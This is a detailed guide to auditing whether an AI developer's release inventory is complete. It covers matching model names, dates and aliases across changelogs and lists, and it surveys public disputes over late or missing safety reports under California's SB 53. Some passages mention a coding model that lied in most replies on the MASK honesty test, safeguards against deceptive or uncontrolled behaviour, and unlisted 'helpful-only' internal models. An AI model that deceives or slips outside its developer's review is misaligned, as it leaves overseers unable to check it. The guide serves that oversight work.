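The auditor starts with a period, such as the calendar year 2026, and a cut-off rule. The rule should specify which event dates a release and which time zone applies. For example, a release might count towards 2026 if the first user outside the test team got access between 1 January and 31 December of that year, California time.

Two accurate records can date the same release to different years. The volunteer-run list of OpenAI models at endoflife.date gives 18 December 2025 as the release date of GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI's changelog dates its API release to 14 January 2026. The earlier date is probably when the model became available in OpenAI's own coding tools. An auditor who took only the 2026 entries from each source would find the model in the changelog and wrongly conclude that the list had omitted it.

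Two records can give widely different dates for the same release. For GPT-Live-1, a voice model, the volunteers' date is 8 July 2026 and the changelog's is 10 September, 64 days later. A release near the start or end of the period may therefore fall inside it in one record and outside it in the other. The remedy is to extract some extra weeks on either side of the period, match everything, and apply the cut-off rule afterwards. If the list has only a few dozen rows, it is simplest to search all of it for each name, whatever the date.

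Public records can also give different dates because of time zones. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported a new ChatGPT model at 00:09 UTC on 24 November, when it was still the afternoon of 23 November in California. OpenAI's changelog dates the matching API update to 24 November.

### Choosing the unit of count

The unit is whatever gets its own row. There are four main candidates, and OpenAI's 2026 releases include an example of each.

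| Unit | A new row when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A new fixed version reaches users | A second version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, 6 August |
| Alias change | An existing name starts to point to a different version | chat-latest, 24 November |
| Configuration | The developer offers an existing model with different software or settings around it | gpt-6-astra-healthcare, 24 November |
| Access tier | A new group of users gets a model that others already had | GPT-5.6 Sol opens to all API customers, 9 July |

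The number of releases depends on the unit counted, as the example of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and released the model in the API on 9 July. The changelog lists the July release but not the preview. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while people using Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version. Counting names gives one release that summer, counting versions gives at least two, and also counting each widening of access gives three.

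The best unit is usually the finest one that the records can support, because the auditor can't split a row later. If the inventory has one row for "GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026", the auditor can't recover the date on which preview customers got the model. The auditor can still group finer rows for a reader who only wants the number of models.

The unit should also suit the control being tested. For example, if the developer's policy requires a new safety review whenever access widens, each widening needs its own row, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

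### Building a key

A key is a set of fields that should be identical when two entries describe the same thing. For models, the useful fields are the developer, the family, the version and the snapshot date.

| Name in the record | Developer | Family | Version | Snapshot date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 | openai | gpt-image | 2 | 2026-04-21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | openai | gpt-astra | 6 | blank |
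| us.openai.gpt-6-astra | openai | gpt-astra | 6 | blank |
| gpt-6-astra-healthcare | openai | gpt-astra-healthcare | 6 | blank |
| chat-latest | openai | chat-latest | blank | blank |

To fill in the fields, the program first normalises each name by removing spelling differences that carry no information. It changes capitals to lower case and spaces to hyphens, and removes prefixes that a reseller has added. For instance, *GPT-6 Astra* on AWS has the name openai.gpt-6-astra on one endpoint, and us.openai.gpt-6-astra or global.openai.gpt-6-astra on another, depending on where Amazon processes the request. All three should produce the same key, though the auditor should keep the original names in a separate column.

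Some differences between names are invisible on screen. OpenAI's *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian edition of its release notes, has the name GPT-6.1 Terra with an ordinary hyphen in a heading and a non-breaking hyphen in the text below. A program that compares characters would treat these as two different names, so it should first convert all hyphens to one standard character and all spaces to another.

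It is easy to normalise names too much by removing words like "mini", "cyber" and "healthcare", which usually separate one model from another. The endoflife.date list has a row for omni-moderation, a content filter from 2024. If the program accepted any name that begins with a listed name, it would match omni-moderation-csam-latest, a classifier released in November 2026, to that row.

The snapshot date would be the most valuable field, but it is often blank. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, with no date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also listed a single undated snapshot in late August, when two versions of that name were in use. An auditor can't tell those versions apart using a key built from public names. An auditor with inside access should add the version number from the model registry or the serving configuration to the key.

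### The matching algorithm

With the rules settled, the rest fits in a few lines:

```
extract LIST and REFERENCE for the period plus a margin
split grouped entries until each line is one unit
give each line a key: developer, family, version, snapshot date

for each line r in REFERENCE:
    C = lines in LIST with the same key as r
    if C is empty:
        C = lines in LIST that the alias table connects to r on r's date
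    if C has exactly one line, and its event type and date agree with r:
        link the two
    else:
        a person compares r with LIST lines close in date or description,
        links it to none, one or several, and logs why

apply the cut-off rule
report REFERENCE lines without a link    (possible omissions)
report LIST lines without a link         (possible errors in the list)
report LIST lines with several links     (check each link)
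```

The matching rule needs a limit on how far apart two dates can be and still agree, such as three days. The event types must also match, so that a new model isn't confused with a later change to the same model. Without these two conditions, every later change to chat-latest would match the row for its launch.

The reference usually combines several records, and the same steps can merge them. Suppose the invented developer's catalogue, changelog, billing data and registry contain a total of 130 entries for the year. Most describe the same releases under different names, and merging them leaves 46. If the program fails to merge two entries for the same release, the total becomes 47 and the inventory appears to have one more omission than it does.

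#### The alias table

Some names differ too much for any spelling rule to match them. The volunteers' "GPT-5.3 Chat" is gpt-5.3-chat-latest in OpenAI's changelog, and their "Whisper" is whisper-1. The auditor records such pairs in a table, with the evidence for each match and the dates when it starts and stops being valid.

The dates are necessary because an alias can refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's reference page for the alias chat-latest lists only one snapshot, also called chat-latest. The changelog has six entries for the alias between May and November 2026, and none gives the new version a distinct name. Other documents identify most of these versions.

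| Changelog date | Likely version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | The entry describes the latest Instant model and recommends GPT-5.5 to API customers |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | A release note of the same date describes an update in both ChatGPT and the API |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | A safety report names a June update and links to release notes of 24 June |
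| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Same date and same subscribers |
| 7 October | Unknown | The entry has only a general description |
| 24 November | GPT-6.2 Sol, tuned for chat | News reports from the same day, with a similar description |

In its note for 28 May, OpenAI (2026) calls the release "GPT-5.5 Instant Update". That name shares no distinctive word with "chat-latest", so a program comparing names would not connect them.

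The May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant should be treated as separate models, because a review of one version can be a poor guide to another with the same family name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the PDF of the August safety report, gives test results for simulated long conversations about self-harm. The original GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policy in 83.9% of replies, the May update in 85.2% and the June update in 96.7%.

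#### Matching by date and description

When names fail, a person has to compare dates and descriptions. Dates alone are dangerous, because a busy developer releases something most weeks. Suppose the 38 rows in the invented developer's inventory fall on random days of the year, and one omitted release has no row. The chance that at least one unrelated row lies within k days of it is

1 − (1 − (2k + 1) / 365)^38,

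which is about 27% for one day and 80% for a week. If the auditor accepted any row within a week as a match, about 6 of the 8 omitted releases would probably find a false partner, and the inventory would look almost complete. Real releases come in clusters, so the exact figures will differ, but the lesson is the same: the description has to match as well.

The chat-latest entry of 24 November uses an alias that OpenAI defines as the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying subscribers. That day, Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. The entry and the article very likely refer to the same release. Only the snapshot number in OpenAI's own systems would settle the question, so an auditor with access should ask for it.

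#### One row, several entries

Requiring a one-to-one match between inventory rows and independent records would create false gaps. If a developer launches a large and a small model together, its staff may reasonably enter both in one row, while the API catalogue has two identifiers. Linking both identifiers to that row is correct if the row clearly covers both models.

But a vague row can match too many records. A row called "chat model updates, 2026" would match all six chat-latest entries, and the auditor would count them all as listed. When a row has several links, the auditor should look for separate evidence of each release, including a separate safety review if the policy requires one. A single review dated in May, for example, can't cover a version released in November.

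#### Both directions, and a log

The auditor should also check each row of the list against the reference to find rows with no support elsewhere. Somebody may have entered a planned release that never happened, or used a codename that nobody else did. Such a row can explain an apparent omission. For example, an unsupported row for "Project Heron" and an unlisted model released on the same day may well be one release.

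Every decision by a person goes in a log, with the original entries, their dates, the evidence, the reason, and the name of whoever decided. The reason should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "same date, same subscribers, and the release note mentions the API" rather than "same model". A second person should be able to rerun the program with the logged decisions and get the same unmatched items.

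### False matches and false mismatches

A false mismatch is a failure to link two entries for the same release. It wastes time, but somebody will investigate the leftover entry and usually find the cause. A false match links entries for different releases, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. If it hides an unreviewed model, the audit will miss a model it was meant to find. The automatic steps should therefore be strict, even if that leaves more entries for people to check.

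Matching by name alone could produce a false match for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an inventory had one row with that name, dated July, along with a July safety report. An auditor matching by name would link the August release to that row and treat it as accounted for. OpenAI did publish a separate report for August, explaining that the new versions were distinct from the earlier ones and did not replace them. But if a developer had skipped the second review, matching by name would not reveal the omission.

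The auditor can easily test the program in two ways. With only 38 links at the invented developer, the auditor can read every one. The auditor can also copy the inventory, delete five rows that the program had matched, and run the program again. It should report those five releases as unmatched, plus the eight it found before. If it reports only three of the five, it has matched the other two to other rows, and the rules are too loose.

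### A real comparison: endoflife.date and OpenAI's changelog

Anyone can try the method on public pages. This example tests the volunteers' list of OpenAI models against OpenAI's API changelog. The period, by changelog date, is 26 October to 24 November 2026, inclusive. The example does not test whether OpenAI's internal release inventory is complete, because the volunteers compile their list independently and that inventory is not public.

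The unit is a new identifier, a model name that appears in the changelog's tags for the first time. OpenAI made 14 changelog entries in those 30 days. Eight introduced new identifiers, one updated chat-latest, and five were about other things, such as phone calls and free credits. The entries' tags contain 16 different model names. Three of those (chat-latest, gpt-6-luna and gpt-live-1) had appeared before, so 13 are new.

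The 13 identifiers and their counterparts on the list, as it stood on 26 November, are:

| Changelog date | Identifier | Row on the list | Date on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | gpt-6.1-terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October |
| 30 October | gpt-6-rosalind | None | |
| 4 November | gpt-image-2.6-sunburst | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | 4 November |
| 4 November | gpt-image-2.6-flare | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare | 4 November |
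| 5 November | gpt-6-cyber | GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November |
| 16 November | omni-moderation-csam-latest | None | |
| 17 November | gpt-6.2-astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November |
| 17 November | gpt-6.2-sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November |
| 19 November | gpt-live-1.1 | GPT-Live-1.1 | 19 November |
| 24 November | gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare | None | |
| 24 November | gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare | None | |
| 24 November | gpt-6-astra-healthcare | None | |
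| 24 November | gpt-6.1-sol-healthcare | None | |

Seven of the 13 identifiers are on the list and six are not. The seven matches required normalising only capitals and spaces, and their dates agree exactly. All seven rows on the list dated within the period also have a changelog entry.

Developers can edit old entries, so it helps to compare two copies of the reference. The copies of OpenAI's changelog from 13 November and 25 November contain the same eight entries for 26 October to 5 November, with the same tags. GPT-6.1 Terra needs an extra check because it falls on the first day of the period. OpenAI's release notes also date it to 26 October, but they describe a gradual rollout, so some users probably got it later.

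The volunteers' rules do not fully explain the gap. Their page covers stable models in the OpenAI API and excludes previews and two cybersecurity offerings, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. But OpenAI's *Бележки към версията* (2026), the Bulgarian edition of its release notes, marks the moderation classifier as generally available, so it was not a preview. GPT-6 Rosalind is restricted to approved organisations, but GPT-6 Cyber also requires approval and is on the list. The healthcare configurations were only two days old when the list was copied, so the volunteers may not have added them yet.

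The perfect agreement on dates was partly luck. Eight identifiers first appeared in the changelog from 1 September to 25 October, and the list has all of them except gpt-rosalind-research, but two have different dates. The volunteers date GPT-Image-2.5 Flare to 3 September, five days before its changelog entry, and GPT-Live-1 to July. A program that required the dates to match exactly would report three omissions, two of them false.

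### Changes without a new name

The chat-latest update of 24 November isn't in the table of 13 because its identifier was not new. It still counts as a release under the inventory's definition, because customers who used that identifier got a different model that day. The volunteers have one row for "Chat Latest", dated 5 May. That is enough for tracking how long a name remains usable, which is their purpose, but a list that controls safety reviews would omit five model changes in under seven months if it had only that row.

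A correct program would find the "Chat Latest" row, flag that its date is more than six months off, and pass the pair to a person. The person should leave the November update unmatched, because linking it to the May row on the name alone would be a false match.

The 25 September image fix to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is harder to classify. OpenAI expected it to improve results on visual tasks, including computer use, in which a model operates software by looking at the screen. A model that reads screens better could also be better at tasks that a safety review is supposed to assess, which is a reason to list the fix. The argument against listing it is that developers fix bugs constantly, and an inventory with a row for every fix would soon be useless.

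One workable rule is to count a fix as a release if the developer advises customers to repeat their tests. OpenAI gave that advice for its September fix, but when it fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers they didn't need to do anything. The rule would count only the September fix, which seems right. However, a developer that wanted a shorter list could stop giving the advice. An internal auditor could do better by running the same image evaluations before and after a fix, and counting it as a release if the scores change by more than an agreed amount.

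### How the definition changes the count

The same two pages, over the same 30 days, give very different results depending on what counts as a release.

| What counts as a release | In the changelog | On the list | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models open to any API customer | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| New models, including those for approved customers | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Launches, with models released together counted once | 8 | 5 | 63% |
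| New identifiers | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| New identifiers and alias changes | 14 | 7 | 50% |

The first two rows leave out the four healthcare configurations, which OpenAI describes as existing models paired with software for clinical questions. The first row also leaves out the three models that need approval: GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6 Rosalind and the moderation classifier. The list contains every release if both groups are excluded, and half of the releases if both are counted along with alias changes.

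None of these definitions is dishonest, and the narrowest would suit someone who only wants to know which models an ordinary programmer can use. It would be a bad choice for a safety audit because it excludes, among others, a model that helps people investigate and reproduce software vulnerabilities. If nobody had fixed the definition beforehand, a developer who saw the whole table could pick the top row and accurately describe its list as 100% complete.

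The September fix falls outside the 30 days, so it would not be in that table under any definition of a release. Starting the period on 25 September instead adds one new identifier, gpt-6.1-sol, which is on the list, and another chat-latest update, on 7 October. The list then has 8 of the 14 new identifiers, or 57%. Including both alias changes, and counting the fix once for each of the two models it affected, makes it 8 of 18, or 44%.

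## What do unmatched items reveal?

An unmatched item may be a missing release, but it may also result from differences in spelling, dates or rules about what counts as a release. For the invented developer, the other records contain 53 entries after the first automatic pass. The program matches 33 of them to rows in the inventory and leaves 20 unmatched. Five of the inventory's 38 rows also have no match.

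On investigation, 5 of the 20 unmatched entries are naming differences, 4 are cut-off differences, 3 fall outside the definition of a release, and 8 are true omissions. The 5 entries with naming differences match the 5 inventory rows that had no partner. Removing the 4 entries from other years and the 3 that aren't releases leaves 46 of the 53 entries, and the inventory includes 38 of those.

An auditor who reported the raw result would have claimed 20 missing releases when there were actually 8. The count might have fallen to zero if the auditor had accepted every explanation without evidence.

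### Causes, evidence and likely replies

| Cause | Evidence that settles it | Likely reply from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Naming difference | The same snapshot number or model files behind both names | "It's on the list under its codename" |
| Cut-off difference | The date of first user access, and a row in the neighbouring year's list | "That was last year" |
| Outside the definition | A written exclusion that is older than the test, and facts that fit it | "That isn't really a release" |
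| Late entry | The inventory's edit history | "It's on the list now" |
| True omission | Proof that users had access, and no row under any name | "Somebody forgot the form" |
| Listed release that never happened | No requests from users and no serving configuration | "The launch slipped" |
| Deliberate exclusion | A message, instruction or filter showing that someone knew of the release and left it out | "The project was confidential" |

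Anyone can claim that two names refer to the same model, so the auditor should ask for the snapshot number or a checksum, a short code computed from a file that is the same for identical files. The developer must also identify the matching row. At the invented developer, the 5 leftover entries matched the 5 leftover rows one to one. If staff had explained a sixth entry with a row already matched to another entry, the auditor should have asked for a second safety review.

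To classify an unmatched release as a cut-off difference, the auditor has to find it in the other year's list. Suppose staff close each inventory in mid-December and start the next on 1 January. A model that reached users on 20 December then appears in neither list, and each year's auditor may assume that the other list covers it. All 4 of the invented developer's cut-off differences appear in a neighbouring year's list.

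When a developer replies that an unmatched item falls outside the definition, that reply is the hardest to judge, because the developer usually wrote the definition. In August 2025, xAI published a safety policy that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the watchdog AI Lab Watch had pointed out the apparent breach.

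That dispute was about a threshold, but developers can give the same answer about a list. The auditor should check whether the exception was in writing before the release. If it was, the developer followed the rule, though the auditor can still criticise it as a bad one. The auditor should give no weight to an exception that first appears after a bad result. The invented developer's 3 items all fit exclusions it had already written down: a dummy model for testing the deployment gate, a new price tier, and a speed increase that left the model unchanged.

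A late entry is easy to miss because the inventory looks complete by the time anyone checks it. If a new row triggers the safety review and staff add the row three weeks after launch, the review is probably at least three weeks late. The auditor should save a copy of the inventory before asking for any other record, and count any row that appears after the first question as an omission.

Listed releases that never happened do less obvious damage. Staff sometimes add a planned launch to the inventory, complete its review and then cancel the launch. Each such row counts as a success in the results, although nothing was released. It can also hide an omission from anyone who compares only totals, because one extra row offsets one missing row.

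A gap in the list looks the same whether someone excluded a project deliberately or forgot to file a form, so the auditor can't infer a motive from it. Evidence of motive has to come from people, their messages, or perhaps a filter in the query that produced the list. Secrecy can justify hiding a project's name from most staff, but it doesn't justify leaving the project off the list, since a row can carry a code number and have restricted access. Under paragraph .42 of AS 2315, finding fraud ordinarily calls for broader consideration than finding an error. If someone did mean to mislead the auditor, that would cast doubt on every extract the same person supplied.

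### Patterns across the records

A release missing from the developer's inventory usually appears in some of the other records but not all. Which records it appears in is a good clue to what went wrong, although the auditor still has to confirm the cause.

If customers paid for a model that is missing from the inventory, they almost certainly used it. The billing identifier might instead refer to a processing speed, which can be checked in the usage records if they include the snapshot name. If it does refer to an unlisted model, finance staff knew about a release that the safety team may not have known about, and a product team can evidently set a price without filling in the release form. The easiest fix is probably for finance not to issue a billing identifier for any model that isn't in the inventory.

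Promotion without an announcement is weaker evidence. Staff may have cleared a version that never received a request, and so was never released. If the request log shows use by hundreds of engineers or a few outside accounts, the version was released and the developer chose not to publicise it. Companies have ordinary reasons for this, such as a customer who wants privacy. The auditor should still test these releases early, because journalists and customers are unlikely to ask for the safety reports.

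The opposite pattern, an announcement without a promotion, is often harmless. The launch may have slipped, the announcement may describe a model that was already running, or the company may have announced the launch in advance. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, includes a plan to add Grok 4.5 to the company's consumer apps "at a later date". An auditor would expect no promotion for those apps until then. But if the request log shows people using an announced model with no recorded promotion, the model reached them by a route that bypasses the registry.

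The most worrying pattern is a model that was served to users but has no registry entry. A registry extract that omits a project or region would produce the same pattern, so the auditor should rule that out first. If the extract is complete, someone loaded the model directly from a file. If approvals are recorded only as a status in the registry, the model has no recorded approval. The log entry for the endpoint should identify who created the endpoint, and that person may be the only one who can say whether anyone tested the model.

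### Correcting the population and testing the omissions

The auditor adds the 8 omitted releases to the invented developer's population, which brings it to 46, and should mark the new rows so that next year's auditor can see how many were added. The original list stays in the working papers as evidence of what staff had recorded before the test.

Because there are only 8 omissions, the auditor should test all of them, asking for the same evidence as for a listed release. Five have a review from before the release and 3 have no review. Management will probably offer to review those 3 immediately, and it should. A review done after the auditor asks repairs the failure, but the release still counts as an exception.

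If people are still using an unreviewed model, the auditor should tell management that day rather than wait for the report. Management can then decide whether to restrict access until the reviewers finish. The company's lawyers should also check whether the release needed a public report under California's law.

An auditor who has already sampled the listed releases needn't start again. If the auditor tested n of the 38 and found f failures, the estimated failure rate for all releases is

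(38 × f / n + 3) / 46.

The auditor tested all 8 omitted releases, so the 3 failures among them are an exact count. None of the 10 listed releases in the sample failed, so the estimated failure rate across all 46 releases is 3/46. The remaining uncertainty is about the 28 listed releases that the auditor did not test.

### Finding the cause

It helps to know whether the missing rows and the missing reviews are connected. If 3 unreviewed releases were scattered at random among 46, the chance that all 3 would fall among the 8 omitted ones is

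(8 × 7 × 6) / (46 × 45 × 44) ≈ 0.4%.

Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, and the auditor should look for something that causes both.

Suppose 6 of the 8 omissions came from one team that made only 10 of the 46 releases. If omissions were spread randomly across the releases, that team would have 6 or more of them about once in 1,900 tries. The auditor finds that the team's old deployment tool doesn't open the release form that schedules a review. Somebody on the team remembered to request a review for only 3 of the 6 releases. The other 2 omissions came from staff elsewhere who forgot the form but had arranged reviews directly.

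Retiring the old tool, or making it block any model without an inventory row, would be better than a reminder to all staff, which management might propose. A reminder might have prevented the 2 forgotten forms, but it relies on people's memory, which already failed for the team with the old tool. Until the tool is retired or changed, its log is worth searching in full, since anything it has deployed may be missing from the inventory.

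### Reconsidering earlier samples

The old tool may have caused omissions in earlier years too. Suppose the previous year's auditor drew 25 listed releases, found no failures and concluded that every release had a review. The 25 results are still valid for that year's list, but they no longer give enough support for the conclusion about every release. The auditor or the company should tell anyone who relied on that conclusion.

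Whether the auditor can repair the earlier conclusion depends on which records survive. Invoices probably do, but logs kept for only 90 days will be gone unless someone archived them. If the auditor can't rebuild the earlier population, they should withdraw the claim about every release and keep only the narrower claim about the list.

Other people will have used the same list. The safety lead's quarterly checks covered 38 releases at most, and the company may have told customers or regulators that it reviews every model. Someone should collect any such statements and correct the ones that are wrong.

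### Rating the two failures separately

The invented developer's list omitted 8 of 46 releases, about 17%, and 3 of those 8 had no review. The auditor's report should rate these two problems separately, even though the old tool contributed to both. Another developer might omit 8 releases but review them all, and a third might list every release but skip 3 reviews. A single combined rating would make those two developers look alike, although they need to fix different things.

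Under paragraph .64 of AS 2201, a financial auditing standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, not on whether one has occurred. By that reasoning, the weakness in the inventory would deserve a serious rating even if all 8 omitted releases had passed a review, because the company had no reliable way to notice one that hadn't passed. A second control could justify a milder rating, for example if finance staff had been comparing new billing identifiers with the inventory each month and had caught most omissions within weeks.

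How serious the missing reviews are depends on what each model can do, who could use it and for how long. The late reviews found nothing wrong with these 3 models, which is good news, but the company did not know that when it released them. The rule in paragraph .64 applies here as well, even if management points to those results.

The developer may also object that 17% is unfair because most of the omitted releases were minor. The auditor can answer by describing each of the 8 in the report, so readers can judge how much each one matters. Dropping the minor ones from the count would be a mistake, since nobody at the company had decided they were minor when they were released.

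### Public cases of missing or late safety documents

Outsiders can't see a developer's inventory, but they can compare its releases with the safety documents it publishes. California's SB 53 leaves much of this checking to them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

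A missing document is different from a missing inventory entry. A developer can list a model, test it thoroughly and publish nothing, or it can publish a system card for a model that its staff forgot to list. The public evidence does not show what was on the internal list in any of the cases below.

Sometimes the comparison finds no gap. OpenAI lists its cards on a page called *Deployment safety*. In a copy whose first entry was the card for November's image classifier, all six identifiers added to the API changelog from 26 October to 16 November 2026 appear to have a card or an addendum. Matching them requires some of the matching rules, because gpt-6-rosalind appears as GPT-Rosalind-6 and one card seems to cover both new image models. The page also had an addendum for a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, which added no new identifier to the changelog. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is less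 useful here because it gives the date of each card's latest update, which doesn't show whether the first edition was on time.

#### Documents that came late

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published a model card about three weeks after the release, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

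In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In May, the company had promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was fully available. That timetable treats a preview as less than a full release, but a release inventory should still list the preview.

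xAI's Grok 4 had no system card when it came out in July 2025, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July. Some critics went further and accused xAI of not testing the model at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, called it "false" that xAI had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. xAI's card for Grok 4 bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. If Hendrycks was right, the company did at least some testing and was late in publishing it. Outsiders couldn't check, because that takes test results with dates.

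The same company may have been late again a year later. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported an argument by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that the company may have broken SB 53 by publishing no transparency report with the model. *AISN #77* did not include a reply from the company. The model card is dated 14 July. If the law covers Grok 4.5 and the company published nothing else on launch day, the report was six days late.

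Some results changed greatly when SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July. Claude Opus 4.8 had originally scored 0.0% on a test of reproducing software vulnerabilities because it refused the tasks, and its revised score was 78.1%. Grok 4.5's score on a search test fell from 85.3% to 38.4%, but this is probably a copying mistake, because the revised search scores for Grok and Opus are identical to their scores on an unrelated database test. Anyone checking a release against its card therefore can't assume that a published result is correct.

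#### A developer that saw no need for a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to API customers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI did publish standard safety results on a web page. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI also made the model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers.

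The spokesperson's answer suggests that someone decided not to publish a card, which is better than an oversight. An auditor would want to see the rule that exempts such models and check that it predates the launch. GPT-4.1 should still be in the inventory even if it was exempt from a card, with a row for the API launch and, if the definition of a release counts new groups of users, another for ChatGPT.

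#### Models that users found for themselves

On 27 September 2025, users reported that ChatGPT was sending some conversations to what appeared to be a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which they couldn't match to any public document. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* attributes the discovery to telemetry, technical data about how the service handled each message. The Decoder reported that users also found a second name, gpt-5-a-t-mini, to which ChatGPT seemed to send requests for possibly illegal things.

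Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if a user asked. OpenAI had described routing for people in "acute distress" on 2 September, but Lex found nothing at the time that connected it with gpt-5-chat-safety.

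OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, concerns an update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI deployed on 3 October, so it is weak evidence about the models that users had named in September. An auditor with access to the serving configurations could find out what those names referred to. Any new snapshot needed its own row in the inventory, while an existing model with different instructions needed a separate row only if the definition counts configurations.

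#### Disputes about what a review had to cover

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and published a system card with it, so matching releases to cards would not have revealed a problem. The Midas Project still accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in models with a "high" cybersecurity risk rating, which OpenAI had given this model. The watchdog saw no sign of those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

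OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It reads the wording as requiring the safeguards only if a high-risk model can also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted that it has no definitive test for this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public finding since.

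OpenAI's reading of the rule may be right, but clarifying a rule in the same document that reports the result is bad practice. An auditor would ask whether anyone had written that reading down before the model's score was known.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a broader complaint that the Midas Project made in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI had not published a tier for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company said that it was confident it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. No outcome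 has become public.

An internal auditor could settle the factual part by asking for the tiers that staff assigned to each of the three releases, and when they assigned them. If the tiers exist, OpenAI at most failed to publish them. If nobody assigned any, part of the promised assessment didn't happen, and a complete release inventory would not have prevented that.

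## What if a release appears in none of the records?

The invented developer's 46 known releases each appear in at least one record. A release that appears in none would be missing from that total as well as from the inventory, and matching would not find it. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many items appear on none of the lists, but a developer's records probably don't meet the assumptions behind their method. If someone is hiding a release, the auditor needs other kinds of evidence.

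### Releases that leave few traces

Free models can be missing from the billing data, and restricted models can be missing from the public pages. A model for staff can be missing from both. If an engineer loads it directly from a file and nobody logs the requests, no record will show it.

Brundage and colleagues describe systems that a developer may run alongside its main product, such as preview builds for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and models copied to a customer's own data centre. In the last case the customer's servers handle the requests, so a contract may be the developer's only evidence of the release. The paper uses the term "portfolio blindness" for overlooking such systems, as when an auditor correctly finds that the flagship model is well controlled but misses a riskier one elsewhere.

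Internal models are probably the largest gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so an unlisted internal model may have weaker safeguards than anything on sale. Internal models can also change continuously, because no customer needs a stable version. A team that retrains its coding assistant slightly every night may never consider any one version a release.

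A developer's staff may start using a model long before its launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If that use counts as a release, an inventory that starts with the first outside customers leaves out an earlier release.

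Several records can also omit the same release. If one deployment tool writes the registry entry, creates the billing identifier and drafts the changelog, a model that engineers deploy without the tool will be missing from all three.

### Estimating the number of unseen releases

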